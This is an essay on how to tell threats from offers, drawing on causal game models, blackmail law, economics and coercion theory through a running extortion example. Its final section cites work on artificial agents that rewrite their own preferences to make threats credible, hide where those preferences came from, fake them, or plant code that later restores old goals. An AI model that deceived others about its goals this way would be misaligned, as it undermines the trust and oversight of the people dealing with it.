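Causal models offer a more exact way to change one fact while holding the others fixed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends these models to games. In its diagrams, arrows show what affects what. Blair's demand affects Victor's choice, and both affect the payoffs. A second layer adds a variable for each player's decision rule, which states what the player does in each situation. Arrows lead to each rule from whatever it depends on. Blair's rule depends on Victor's because she plans around what she expects him to do.

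To intervene on a variable, the modeller cuts the arrows leading into it, sets its value by hand and works out what follows. This answers the worry about the Moon, because the modeller builds a new, consistent model that differs from the old one in one place, instead of adding a false statement that contradicts the old description. A commenter called red75 had similarly suggested to Nesov that the imagined worlds obey different theories but share the part of reality an agent can see before it decides.

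In a game, it also matters whether the players know about the intervention. Hammond and colleagues call it pre-policy if it happens before the players choose their rules, so that they can adapt, and post-policy if it happens afterwards, when they can't. In their example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire him, knowing only whether he went. Getting the job raises his payoff by 5, and going to university lowers it by 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

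Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. The firm keeps the hiring rule it already had, so on average he gets 3.5 if it hires graduates and −1.5 if it doesn't. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether he goes, and the firm knows this before it sets its rule. The firm can no longer learn anything about him from a degree. It earns 0.5 on average by hiring everyone and loses 0.5 by hiring no one, so it hires everyone. He gets 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25.

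The coin flip makes the worker unresponsive to incentives, and the firm adapts to him as Blair adapts to Victor in the test. We set Victor's decision rule to "never pay", tell Blair, and recompute her best strategy. She leaves no deposit and makes no demand, so the baseline is 0. If we set the rule after she has chosen her strategy, we get −10 instead, the result when she doesn't know that Victor will never pay. The test therefore has to set the rule before she chooses, which is called a pre-policy intervention.

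But the worker's coin is fair only because the example stipulates it. Victor's rule could equally be "always pay" or "toss a coin", and the calculation would work the same way. Hammond and colleagues even allow for players who choose whatever gives them the lowest expected payoff. If Victor were such a player, he would refuse Blair if she threatened harm, since −10 is lower than −4, and pay her if she asked without threatening anything, since −4 is lower than 0. This would be very foolish, but he would still be responding to incentives.

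The other versions of Victor require different interventions. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, show how to build any intervention from four basic ones: fixing a variable, fixing the rule or distribution behind it, adding a variable and removing one. To make Victor absent, we remove his decision. To make him deaf to messages, we remove the arrow from Blair's demand to his choice. To make him indifferent to harm, we change how his payoff depends on it and let him choose his best rule again. In that case, we still have to measure the baseline with his old payoffs, because the real Victor does mind the harm. All six versions are legitimate interventions, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

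Mishra and colleagues also allow some players to know about an intervention while others don't. Earlier work assumed that either everyone knew or nobody did, which is too coarse for Blair's protection racket. MBlume's test changes only what Blair believes, so Victor's neighbour still takes a fire as a sign of what happens to people who refuse. If the neighbour also knows that Victor would never have paid, the modeller has to reconsider what the neighbour would infer from the fire.

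Because Blair really made her demand, we also have to choose how much of the play we observed should carry over when we imagine changing the game. Under Hammond and colleagues' "simplicity principle", we forget how everyone was playing and solve the whole game again. Under their "closest possible world principle", we keep every decision rule that the change couldn't have affected. They mostly use the simplicity principle, which is easier, but admit that it can throw away information.

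Suppose Blair and a rival have divided the city between them, for reasons that have nothing to do with Victor, and either could have ended up with his street. The rival smashes windows for fun, which would cost Victor 3. We learn from Blair's demand that the street is hers. If we keep that fact, the baseline is 0. If we solve the whole game again, the rival might have the street, so −3 is also possible. Keeping the fact seems better here, since Victor wants to know how Blair would have treated him.

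### Rocks, thermostats and shop clerks

We could also answer Sawin's question by defining what it takes to respond to incentives and then removing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time instead, and the mouse knew it, the mouse would go left, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

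On this definition, an unresponsive Victor isn't an agent, at least where paying is concerned. We could test whether he is unresponsive by changing what happens when he pays or refuses and seeing whether his behaviour changes. But the definition doesn't settle whether an unresponsive Victor pays. A Victor who always pays and a Victor who never pays both fail to be agents, so Sawin's objection still applies to the formal definition.

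Removing Victor's incentives, instead of his ability to respond to them, doesn't help either. If he stays perfectly rational but nothing he does can affect his payoff, every option is equally good. To keep agents from changing their behaviour for no reason, Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent has a fixed order of preference among its decision rules and uses the first of the equally good ones. Whether Victor pays or refuses then depends on which comes first in his order, and someone has to choose that order.

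The definition does help determine how much of the target has to be unresponsive. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

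A clerk in a chain of shops may be in the same position. If head office forbids clerks to pay extortionists and the clerk always obeys, Blair can't make him pay. She may still burn the shop if she thinks head office will change the rule after enough fires. To tell whether her demand is a threat, we have to imagine that she believes head office won't respond to fires either. The same applies to Christiano's manipulator, who has a reason to attack as long as the target's way of learning responds to attacks, even if the target's next move is already fixed.

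How far back to go depends on what the modeller puts in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a real decision, their method will label the things that decision directly affects as decisions instead. If we leave out head office, the clerk's refusal looks like his own decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the stronger objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a "mechanism", their term for the rule or distribution behind another variable. We can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

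*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also replaces the yes-or-no question about agency with a continuous measure. Responsiveness to incentives can come in degrees too, and the test doesn't need a target who ignores them completely. Suppose Victor pays half the time when Blair simply asks, which earns her 2 on average. If she commits to harming him when he refuses, and he then pays with probability *r*, she earns 4*r* − (1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 2 only if *r* is above 0.6. If the threat raises Victor's chance of paying from 50% to 58%, he responds to incentives a little, but Blair still does better by simply asking.

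## Do other baselines separate threats from offers better?

Working out what an unresponsive Victor would do takes some effort, so a baseline that didn't involve him would be useful. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and forum writers have proposed several. These baselines mostly give the same result for Blair's case, but their results differ when the threatener has some other reason to do the harm.

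### Starting from a default

Stuart Armstrong, who had argued with Nesov about what distinguishes a blackmailer from his victim, drew extortion as a game tree. The threatener first either lets a default outcome happen or makes a threat. If she makes a threat, the target surrenders or resists, and if he resists, she either carries out the threat or doesn't. Armstrong calls the threat extortion if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than the default would and she made it only to force him to surrender.

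Blair's demand is extortion because −10 is worse than 0. The seller can also threaten to keep the item, and Armstrong describes trade negotiations as a series of threats to walk away. But her threat isn't extortion, because if she keeps the item Victor gets 0, the same as if she had never spoken.

Armstrong stresses that the definition has nothing to do with fairness. People can extort fair treatment, and he thinks many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default.

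He also thinks that disagreement about the default is a key reason why extortion is hard to identify in real life. A commenter on one of his threads gave the example of two partners who have to do the dishes and the laundry, where the laundry is more work. If it is unclear who does what today, "if you do the dishes, I will do the laundry" is an offer. If custom already gives her the laundry, "unless you do the dishes, I won't do the laundry" is blackmail.

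Suppose he values clean laundry at 5 and doing the dishes at -2. In both versions, he gets 3 if he does the dishes and 0 if he doesn't. With no custom, the default is 0 and she is making an offer. With the custom, the default is 5 and both of his options are worse.

Another commenter replied that her refusal is more like theft than blackmail, because she really would rather not do the laundry. The unresponsive-target test supports this reply. If she would skip the laundry for a partner who was never going to wash the dishes, the baseline is 0 even if the laundry is customarily her job. He may have a fair complaint about the custom, but a reputation for refusing to give in wouldn't get her to do the laundry.

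Armstrong suggests that having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. That seems right for a couple dividing the housework, but it helps less when one side gains by disputing the default. As another commenter pointed out, an extorter would like the target to believe that things would have gone much worse without the deal.

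### Harm to both sides

Game theorists often define a threat by the threatener's incentives instead, as a conditional plan to do something that would hurt both sides. This simplifies Schelling's idea that the speaker would prefer not to do what she threatens.

The Model Penal Code, a template for American states' criminal laws, contains a similar idea. Its list of criminal threats, which Ginsburg and Shechtman discuss in *Blackmail* (1993), ends with threats to "inflict any other harm which would not benefit the actor". One of the drafters' examples is a professor who gets property from a student by threatening to fail him.

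In Armstrong's example, a maker agrees to build a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention the colour because the choice seems obvious. Black paint costs £1, green paint costs £150, and the customer much prefers black. The maker then commits to painting the car green unless the customer pays another £10.

Green paint would cost the maker an extra £149 and give the customer a car he doesn't want, so this is a threat. The unresponsive-target test gives the same result, since a maker who expected no extra money would use black. A commenter noted that the case changes if green paint costs only 50p, because the maker would then save 50p by using it and would do so for any customer who wasn't going to pay more. The £10 would then pay for a colour that the contract never promised.

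The definition has more trouble with ordinary bargaining. Suppose the seller insists on 5.50 and turns down Victor's 4. Her refusal leaves each of them 2 worse off than if she had sold, so the definition counts every firm price as a threat. We can avoid this result by comparing her refusal with no deal, but that brings back the default the definition was supposed to avoid. Whether a refusal can be a threat matters again when the target is the one who commits.

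It also excludes some things most people call blackmail. In another forum example, a tabloid has offered Baron $100,000 for Countess's letters, and he offers to sell them to her for $50,000. Publishing would make him money, so he isn't threatening to hurt himself. The commenter who invented the case thought ordinary speakers would still call it blackmail. But he or she also thought Countess should treat Baron differently from a second man, Baronet, who would have to pay to publish his letters. Committing to refuse Baronet makes sense because he then has no reason to approach her, whereas Baron will sell to the tabloid if she refuses him.

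Ginsburg and Shechtman apply the same reasoning to a bookmaker whose client owes him a debt that the courts won't enforce. The bookmaker threatens to tell the client's pious parents about the gambling unless the client pays. If the bookmaker reasonably expects the parents to pay the debt, he would gain by telling them, and Ginsburg and Shechtman consider his demand lawful bargaining. Otherwise, they consider it blackmail. The client hears the same words in both cases and has the same reason to be upset.

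### Removing threats from the game

Another baseline could be what would happen if nobody could make threats, much like the one Elhauge uses for the law. One commenter in the forum discussion tried to define the status quo this way, by imagining the time between moves stretched towards infinity, so that later rewards and punishments no longer mattered to anyone, and then solving the game. Solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own.

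In this version, Victor has no reason to fear a later attack, and Blair has no reason to launch one. The baseline is 0, so her demand is a threat. The protection racket also counts as a threat, because the neighbour's payment comes after the fire, so it gives Blair no reason to start it. That matches ordinary usage better than the unresponsive-target test did.

However, the future also gives people reasons to behave well. Suppose that only the fear of prison keeps Blair from breaking into Victor's shop, which would gain her 3 and cost him 7. She commits to breaking in unless he pays her 4. If later punishments don't matter, she breaks in, so Victor's baseline is −7 and her demand looks like an offer. Under the unresponsive-target test, she still fears prison, so his baseline is 0 and the demand is a threat.

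A game can also have several equilibria, as the firefighters' strike does. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Will Sawin treated both sides giving way as the default but noted that this isn't an equilibrium. If the union is going to give way, the city can get 3 instead of 2 by holding out.

In one equilibrium the union gives way and the city gets 3. In another the city gives way and gets 1. In a third, each side gives way with probability one half, and both get 1.5 on average. A union that holds out leaves the city with at most 1, so holding out is a threat if the baseline is 3 or 1.5 but not if it is 1. We would need a further reason to choose one equilibrium as the baseline.

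The commenter doubted that any of this mattered and saw no game-theoretic reason to treat threats that push someone below the status quo differently from other threats. That seems right only if the target's policy can't affect who threatens him.

### What usually happens and what people owe each other

Philosophers have mostly discussed baselines as part of the theory of coercion. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) traces most of this work to Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). Nozick asked whether a proposal makes the consequences of an action better or worse than they would have been in the "normal and expected course of events". He also held that coercion requires the target to give in, so if Victor refuses, Blair has threatened him but hasn't coerced him.

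"Expected" can mean either what we predict or what morality requires. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* distinguishes these as predicted and moral baselines. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats his slave every morning promises one day to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target would prefer, here the moral one, so he calls it a threat.

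Under the unresponsive-target test, whether the proposal is a threat or an offer depends on why the owner beats the slave. It is an offer if he enjoys the beating and would do it anyway, and a threat if he does it only to make the slave obey. Calling it an "offer" means only that the slave can't avoid the beating by being known to refuse, though the word sounds much too kind for a slave owner's proposal.

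The predicted baseline can mistake a price rise for a threat. *Coercion and Moral Responsibility*, an essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, discusses a merchant who raises his prices. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, explains that his customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposes a "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's own contribution to the consequences. Without the merchant, the customers wouldn't have the goods at any price, so even his higher price is an offer.

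A forum commenter suggested a similar test, which is whether you would regret having met the other party. You would regret meeting a protection racketeer, because he has to burn something down or at least show that he can. An insurer may describe a house fire vividly but doesn't start it, so you wouldn't regret meeting one.

But removing the other party also removes the good she would have done for free. The kind stranger at the pond would have saved the drowning child without payment. Without her, the child drowns, so her demand for $1,000 looks like an offer. Victor is glad she was there, but he is $1,000 worse off than he would have been if she had expected him to refuse to pay.

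Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moralized baseline, which depends on what the target is entitled to. Most people think a swimmer has a duty to save a child if the only harm to the swimmer is wet clothes. If they are right, the baseline at the pond is $100,000, and both strangers are making threats. This explains Larks's intuition that asking for money there is blackmail whether or not the stranger cares about the child.

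Classifying the callous stranger's proposal as a threat doesn't settle what Victor should do. If he refuses it for that reason, the child dies, even though she is the one acting wrongly.

Wertheimer may not need to deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts several baselines and thinks the choice between them depends on what is at issue. For example, pressure that would invalidate a confession may not excuse a crime. Victor could similarly use one baseline to decide whether the stranger deserves blame and another to decide whether to pay her.

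These accounts mostly focus on how a proposal changes the target's situation. Anderson called this approach "coercee-focused" in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008). The unresponsive-target test only partly fits that description, because it measures the baseline by what Victor gets but uses Blair's reasons to find that baseline.

### Would anyone have dug it up?

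Economists became interested in blackmail because of a legal puzzle. Someone who finds an embarrassing photograph may usually publish it, and people may usually ask for money, but asking for money not to publish is a crime. Block and McGee (1998), in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, replying to Ginsburg and Shechtman, stress that both acts are legal on their own. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, argues that a right to do something doesn't always include a right to threaten it or sell it. For example, people have a right to vote as they like but not to sell their votes.

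The economic explanation is that blackmail wastes resources. Ginsburg and Shechtman imagine a man who can spend $200 on research to uncover something that the victim will pay $300 to keep quiet. If blackmail were legal, he would make $100 but use up $200 worth of work to produce nothing, which they describe as "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it". The economist Ronald Coase made the same point in a lecture, *Blackmail* (1988), arguing that the resources would be better spent on something of value.

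This suggests asking whether the blackmailer would have gathered the information if the victim couldn't pay him. In Gordon's "central case" of blackmail, the blackmailer wouldn't have, because he collected it only to get something from the victim and has no other wish to publish it.

Ginsburg and Shechtman also use the argument to set a maximum price. Suppose a newspaper will pay a reporter $200 for a story that costs him $180 to research. He decides that publishing it would be wrong and offers to sell his silence to the story's subject. They would let him charge up to $200, since he would have done the research for that amount anyway. If he could charge $300, reporters could profit from researching stories that no newspaper would pay enough for.

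Their reasoning doesn't depend on anyone hiding information. Suppose a man wants a fence for privacy, and any height above six feet is of no use to him. His neighbour would like it lower, to keep her view of a mountain. Under their rule, he may ask to be paid for building less than six feet, but he may not threaten to build ten. He might have to put up the extra four feet to convince her, then take them down once she paid. They would ignore a claim that he wants the extra height out of spite, because courts can't easily find out whether that is true.

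The unresponsive-target test treats the fence the same way, since a man who expected no money would stop at six feet. It treats the reporter differently, because he would sell the story to the newspaper if he thought the subject would never pay. Any price the subject prefers to publication is therefore an offer.

The legal scholar James Lindgren objected that the argument can't explain why selling information found by accident is blackmail. Coase replied that the blackmail itself would still use up resources. Lindgren answered that this is true of any bargain, and that damaging information spreads through gossip anyway.

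Ginsburg and Shechtman's own reply is that if the victim refuses to pay, publishing costs the blackmailer something and gains him only a reputation for carrying out threats, which is useful only if he plans to blackmail someone else. This reply works well for blackmailers who do plan to, but it hardly applies to a man who finds one photograph, collects $300 and never blackmails anyone again. He wastes almost nothing, but his victim is still $300 poorer.

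Shavell (1993) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* that punishing blackmail lets people behave freely, without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing information secret. This reason applies however the blackmailer finds out, because the method doesn't matter to the people who fear being blackmailed.

### The photographer and the couple

Armstrong used a photographer who catches an adulterous couple to show how quickly the verdict of threat or offer can change. We can compare three versions in which the photographer asks the couple for $300 and publication would cost the couple $1,000. The first photographer is a hunter who spent $200 finding the couple. The second is a bystander who was photographing someone else when the couple walked into the shot. Neither could sell the picture, and each would lose $10 by publishing it. The third is a reporter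 who spent $180 on the story and can sell it to a newspaper for $200.

| Test | Hunter | Bystander | Reporter | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's game tree | Threat | Threat | Threat if the default is silence, offer if it is publication | A default, from a norm or a prediction |
| Harm to both sides | Threat | Threat | Not a threat | A prediction |
| Play with threats ruled out | Threat | Threat | Offer | A prediction |
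| What usually happens | Threat | Threat | Offer | A prediction |
| What he owes the couple | Threat if he owes them silence | Threat if he owes them silence | Threat if he owes them silence | A norm |
| The economists' resource test | Wasteful | Not wasteful | Wasteful above $200 | A prediction |
| Unresponsive target | Threat | Threat | Offer | A prediction |

The table assumes that photographers usually leave strangers' affairs alone and that reporters usually publish. For the game tree, it also assumes that the hunter and the bystander stay silent by default.

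*Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (Hardin, 1993) explains why the reporter is hard to classify. The couple would most like him to keep quiet for nothing, would next prefer to pay for his silence, and would like publication least. The deal therefore leaves them worse off than free silence would, but leaves both sides better off than a sale to the newspaper would. Hardin argues that we need a moral theory, not just facts about the case, to decide which baseline is morally right.

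To work out whether a policy of refusing would have protected them, the couple need to predict what the reporter would have done, which they can do without a norm. He would have sold the story. They need a norm to judge whether he has wronged them. Norms can also affect the prediction, since a photographer who believes in leaving strangers alone is more likely to do so.

The predictions become harder when photographers do this regularly. Suppose the bystander plans to sell pictures to other couples, who will pay $300 if they hear that he published the last one. Publishing costs him only $10, so he would do it even if he believed that this couple would never pay. This couple's baseline becomes −$1,000, and his demand counts as an offer under the unresponsive-target test, as Blair's did in the protection racket. The economists' explanation does better here, because publishing is the kind of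 investment in future blackmail that Ginsburg and Shechtman want to discourage.

In another of Armstrong's variations, no photographer looks for couples, but those who happen to work near popular meeting places earn extra money, while the others can't make a profit and change jobs. Each photographer who remains would have taken the same pictures without hope of payment and so passes the resource test, but the trade as a whole fails it because the payments determine who stays in business. As with the clerk whose head office sets the rules, we have to apply the test to whatever responds to the money, not just to the person making the demand.

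### Is legal punishment a threat?

Suppose the state will imprison Victor unless he pays a tax of 4. He would lose 10 by going to prison, and the state would lose 1 by keeping him there. These are the same payoffs as in Blair's demand, so any definition that uses only the payoffs must treat the two cases alike. Armstrong's tree classifies the tax demand as extortion, because imprisoning Victor would hurt both sides and leave him worse off than a default with no tax and no prison.

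The result of the unresponsive-target test depends on why the state punishes people. If it only wanted to make Victor pay, it would leave him alone once it believed he never would, and the tax demand would be a threat. But a state usually wants other taxpayers to see that nonpayers are punished, so it would imprison him anyway. His baseline is then −10, and paying 4 is an improvement. A burglar's baseline is also prison if the state locks him up to keep him out of people's houses, since it would do so even if no punishment could change him.

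We could accept that the law makes threats and say that some threats are justified. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) notes that the philosopher A. John Simmons treats a state's demand for obedience as a paradigm of coercion. Accepting this causes no problem if "threat" is only a description. But it means that "never give in to threats" can't be a good rule for a taxpayer, because the state will carry out its threat whether or not he is known for refusing.

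Under a moral baseline, the tax need not count as a threat. If Victor owes the tax, he isn't entitled to keep the money and stay out of prison, so the state isn't taking away anything that belongs to him. Gordon finds a similar condition in Nozick's later work, which excludes harm that the target deserves. But a racketeer may also insist that the shopkeepers owe him for protection. To answer him, we have to argue about who owes what, which the definition of a threat doesn't settle.

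Hardin compares whole institutions. A legal system with punishment may leave nearly everyone better off than one without it, even though each punishment makes someone worse off. If the tax pays for courts and roads worth 6 to Victor, he is better off by 2 than he would be with no state. That seems a good reason to have the tax. But it can't be the whole difference between a state and a racket, since some rackets also provide services, as one forum commenter said of the Mafia.

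English courts faced the same problem between private parties. The Motor Trade Association fixed car prices and kept a "Stop List" of businesses that broke them, which its members refused to deal with. In 1926, the man in charge of the list offered a garage that had cut prices the choice of paying £250 instead of being listed. A jury convicted him of blackmail. In another case in 1937, the House of Lords cleared the association, reasoning that it could ask for money in place of a lawful act that served its business interests, as long as it wasn't merely trying to enrich itself.

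The unresponsive-target test would also classify the £250 as an offer if the association would have listed the garage anyway to make other garages comply. Making others comply is also why the state imprisons an unresponsive taxpayer and why Blair burns Victor's shop in the racket. The test can't distinguish these cases because their incentives are the same.

Hardin thinks plea bargaining also has the structure of blackmail. A prosecutor agrees to reduce a charge if the defendant pleads guilty, and may press for a much harsher sentence if he doesn't. Lindgren thinks the prosecutor properly bargains with the public's "chip" for the public good, while a blackmailer profits from someone else's chip. Hardin finds this appealing but says Lindgren hasn't derived it from any moral theory.

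Suppose the prosecutor would seek two years for a defendant who was never going to plead guilty, and that any trial would end in conviction. If she proposes one year for a plea and two after a trial, she is making an offer. If she proposes one year for a plea and five after a trial, she has added a threat to that offer, since one year is better than the two-year baseline and five is worse. If she proposes three years for a plea and ten after a trial, both are worse than the baseline, and the whole proposal is a threat. The defendant sees only the two proposed sentences and may have no way to learn that she would otherwise have sought two years.

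## What if the threatener has changed itself to want the harm?

In the original demand, Blair loses 1 by harming Victor, and this small loss is her only reason to leave him alone if he never pays. MBlume noticed that other people therefore have a reason to make themselves sadistic, because their threats would then look like offers.

Suppose that on Wednesday Blair changes her own preferences, so that harming Victor is worth +1 to her instead of −1. On Friday she makes her demand. If he refuses, she gets 1 by harming him and 0 by walking away, so she harms him, and she needs no deposit to commit her to it. She would do so even if he were never going to pay. His baseline therefore falls to −10, and paying 4 appears to leave him 6 better off.

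Simple sadism wouldn't earn Blair any money, though. If she enjoys harming Victor whatever he does, she will harm him even after he pays, because that raises her payoff from 4 to 5, so he has no reason to pay. She instead needs spite, a taste for harming only people who have refused her. She would then make her demand even of a Victor who never pays, because she would enjoy harming him after he refused. The baseline is still −10. We'll suppose from here on that she makes this change.

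Blair's spite has the same effect on Victor as her deposit, because either one makes her prefer doing the harm to walking away once he has refused. *Game Manipulators* (2023), a paper on contracts that players make before a game begins, notes the same equivalence in a model by Wolpert and colleagues, where players can adopt a "persona" with different preferences.

The deposit caused no trouble for the unresponsive-target test as long as Blair believed from the start that Victor would never pay. Spite does cause trouble, because the test uses Blair's payoffs to predict what she would do, and she has changed those payoffs.

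### Running the test before the change

MBlume replied that such people wouldn't have changed themselves if they hadn't expected their target to respond to incentives. We should therefore start the test before Wednesday, when Blair still values harming Victor at −1. If she believes that he will never pay, she expects that becoming spiteful would lead her to make a demand, be refused and harm him, which by her current values is worse than the 0 she gets by staying as she is. So she doesn't change, the baseline returns to 0, and Friday's demand is a threat.

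This depends on judging the change by Blair's old preferences. Someone who is only considering a change has to judge it by the preferences she already has. By Blair's new preferences, spite looks like a good idea because it gets her 1.

MBlume ended the argument with "etc. etc.", and the same move can indeed be repeated. Suppose Blair expects Victor to run the test from Wednesday. On Tuesday she gives herself a wish to become spiteful, worth 2 to her if she fulfils it. On Wednesday, even if she believes that Victor will never pay, she gets 2 − 1 = 1 by becoming spiteful and 0 by staying as she is. So she becomes spiteful, and the baseline is −10 again. Victor has to run the test from Monday instead, but Blair could have prepared for that on Sunday.

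Instead of going back one day at a time, Victor can suppose that the hope that he would pay never influenced anything in Blair's past, and leave everything else as it was. In the causal diagrams that Hammond and colleagues use, we draw an arrow from Victor's decision rule to Blair's preferences as well as to her strategy. We then set his rule to "never pay" and work out her preferences and strategy again. This removes Tuesday's wish and Wednesday's spite together, however many steps Blair took.

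The harder problem for Victor is finding out why Blair wants to harm him. Suppose one Blair was born spiteful and another made herself spiteful to get Victor's money. On Friday they want the same things and say the same words, and Victor loses 10 if he refuses either. Only the second is making a threat, because she would not have changed herself if Victor had had a reputation for refusing, while the first would have come anyway.

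Blair has good reason to show him her spite but hide where it came from. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that artificial agents could let a program examine their code and reveal only their preferences. An extortionist who had made herself spiteful could use such a program to prove her spite without revealing that she had chosen it.

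Asking Blair might not help Victor, even if she is honest. The paper by Miller and colleagues opens with a story about an artificial agent that once cared only about paperclips and has since changed its goals. It worries that its past self may have given it false memories as part of a plan to change it back. If Blair had edited her own memories, she could sincerely tell Victor that she was born this way.

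### When is it worth changing what you want?

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that should cover most cases where an artificial general intelligence (software with general abilities like a person's) would want to change its preferences. It must expect the change to leave it better off by its old preferences, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its preferences at least partly.

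Blair's spite meets the first condition if fewer than 80% of her targets refuse, by the same calculation as for a commitment to certain harm. But it fails the third condition if nobody can see it. Her targets would then make the same decisions as before, so spite would never get her an extra payment, and each refusal she punished would leave her 1 worse off by her old preferences.

She would do even better if Victor believed she was spiteful but she wasn't. She would collect 4 whenever a target paid and lose nothing when one refused. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to realize this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even a real change might not convince those agents, because the one that changed could have hidden a virus near its code that would later restore its old preferences.

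An agent's ability to change itself also makes its good reputation less reassuring. Someone who breaks a promise normally loses the trust of future partners. But an agent that can visibly rewrite itself to be honest can win that trust back, so it has less to lose by breaking its word.

Economists have studied the advantages of changed preferences more generally. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) use "disposition" for a gap between what a player tries to maximize and what the player actually gets. Altruism, spite and overconfidence are examples. They prove that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every family of dispositions, some amount of the disposition makes the player better off.

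The proof separates two effects. The direct effect is that a player with slightly distorted aims chooses a slightly wrong action. This barely lowers the player's payoff, just as a small step near the top of a hill barely changes your height. The indirect effect is that other players see the distortion and adjust to it. In almost every such game, this adjustment changes the player's payoff roughly in proportion to the distortion, so a small distortion in the right direction raises the player's payoff overall.

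In one of their examples, two players each choose a number, and a player who chooses *x* when the other chooses *y* gets *x*(*a* − *by* − *x*). Let *a* be 15 and *b* be 0.5. If both players maximize their payoffs, each chooses 6 and gets 36. Now suppose the first player overrates her own action and behaves as if she got an extra 0.75*x*. If the second player knows this, she chooses 6.4 and he lowers his number to 5.9. He then gets 34.81 and she gets 36.16, which is more than she would get without the bias. If he doesn't know, he stays at 6 while she chooses 6.375, and the bias leaves her worse off, with about 35.86.

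Heifetz and colleagues then suppose that players with higher real payoffs become more common, perhaps because others imitate them. When players can see each other's preferences, the population usually doesn't settle on people who simply maximize their payoffs. In the example, it settles on a bias of about 0.79, even if players see each other's biases with some error. Everyone then gets about 34.9, less than the 36 they would get if nobody were biased.

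However, plain payoff maximizers are stable if nobody can observe preferences at all, according to several papers that Heifetz and colleagues cite, including one by the economist Eddie Dekel and his co-authors.

The general theorems don't cover Blair's demand, because they are about choices that can vary by small amounts. Victor either pays or refuses, and Blair either harms him or doesn't. If she reduces her dislike of the harm from −1 to −0.5, she will still walk away, and nothing else changes. The change helps her only if it makes the harm worth more than 0 to her.

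But observation matters just as much in her case. Suppose a city has many racketeers, the more profitable kinds become more common, and shopkeepers can't tell which racketeers are spiteful. Most shopkeepers pay if more than 40% of racketeers are spiteful, but a few always refuse. While most are paying, mild racketeers collect as much as spiteful ones, but the spiteful ones lose 1 each time they punish a refusal. Spite therefore becomes rarer. Once the spiteful share falls below 40%, all the shopkeepers refuse, and the spiteful racketeers lose even more.

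Imitators also undermine the claim that preferences such as spite can last. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that newcomers can invade a population of inefficient strategies by copying its behaviour and acting efficiently towards each other. But the imitators' strategies are more complicated to learn and carry out, and the paper suggests that this added complexity may play a critical role in what evolves.

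Blair could also make a smaller change than becoming spiteful. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) studies players who commit themselves by sorting payoffs into categories and treating all payoffs in a category as equally good. Someone who says she needs a certain minimum from a deal to pay back her mortgage is doing something like this. If Blair puts −1 and 0 into a single category of "no money", she no longer minds harming Victor, but she doesn't enjoy it. A test that starts on Friday has no definite baseline, since she might or might not harm an unresponsive Victor. If the test starts before she changed, the baseline is 0.

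An agent can also become a harder bargainer by changing its own preferences. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one has visibly changed itself so that it would hate to get less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both have done this, they get nothing. Miller and colleagues think this is close to blackmail, but they can't say exactly how it differs from asking for $50, or from a barista who wants $3.95 for a latte.

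Starting the test before the change doesn't settle whether the $20 is a threat or an offer, because the answer still depends on what an unresponsive opponent would do. If he would reject every split, the baseline is 0 and the $20 is an offer. If he would insist on $50, the first agent would have agreed, having no reason to change itself. The baseline is then $50, and both of his real options, $20 and nothing, are worse. The same problem arose earlier with the seller's price of 5.50. Blair's demand is easier to classify only because nobody thinks Victor should have to negotiate with her.

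### Preferences that nobody chose

MBlume's reply assumes that Blair chose to become spiteful. Suppose instead that she comes from a long line of racketeers. The mild ones earned nothing because nobody believed their threats, so visible spite spread as long as fewer than 80% of targets refused. Blair inherited her spite without choosing it, so there is no earlier, milder Blair to go back to.

Her spite still depends on how targets behaved. If all of them had always been unresponsive, spite would have died out, the baseline would be 0, and her demand would be a threat. If Victor alone were unresponsive, she would be as spiteful as ever, the baseline would be −10, and her demand would be an offer. As in the protection racket, the second answer is better advice for a lone target, though if enough targets refuse, they can make spite unprofitable for the next generation.

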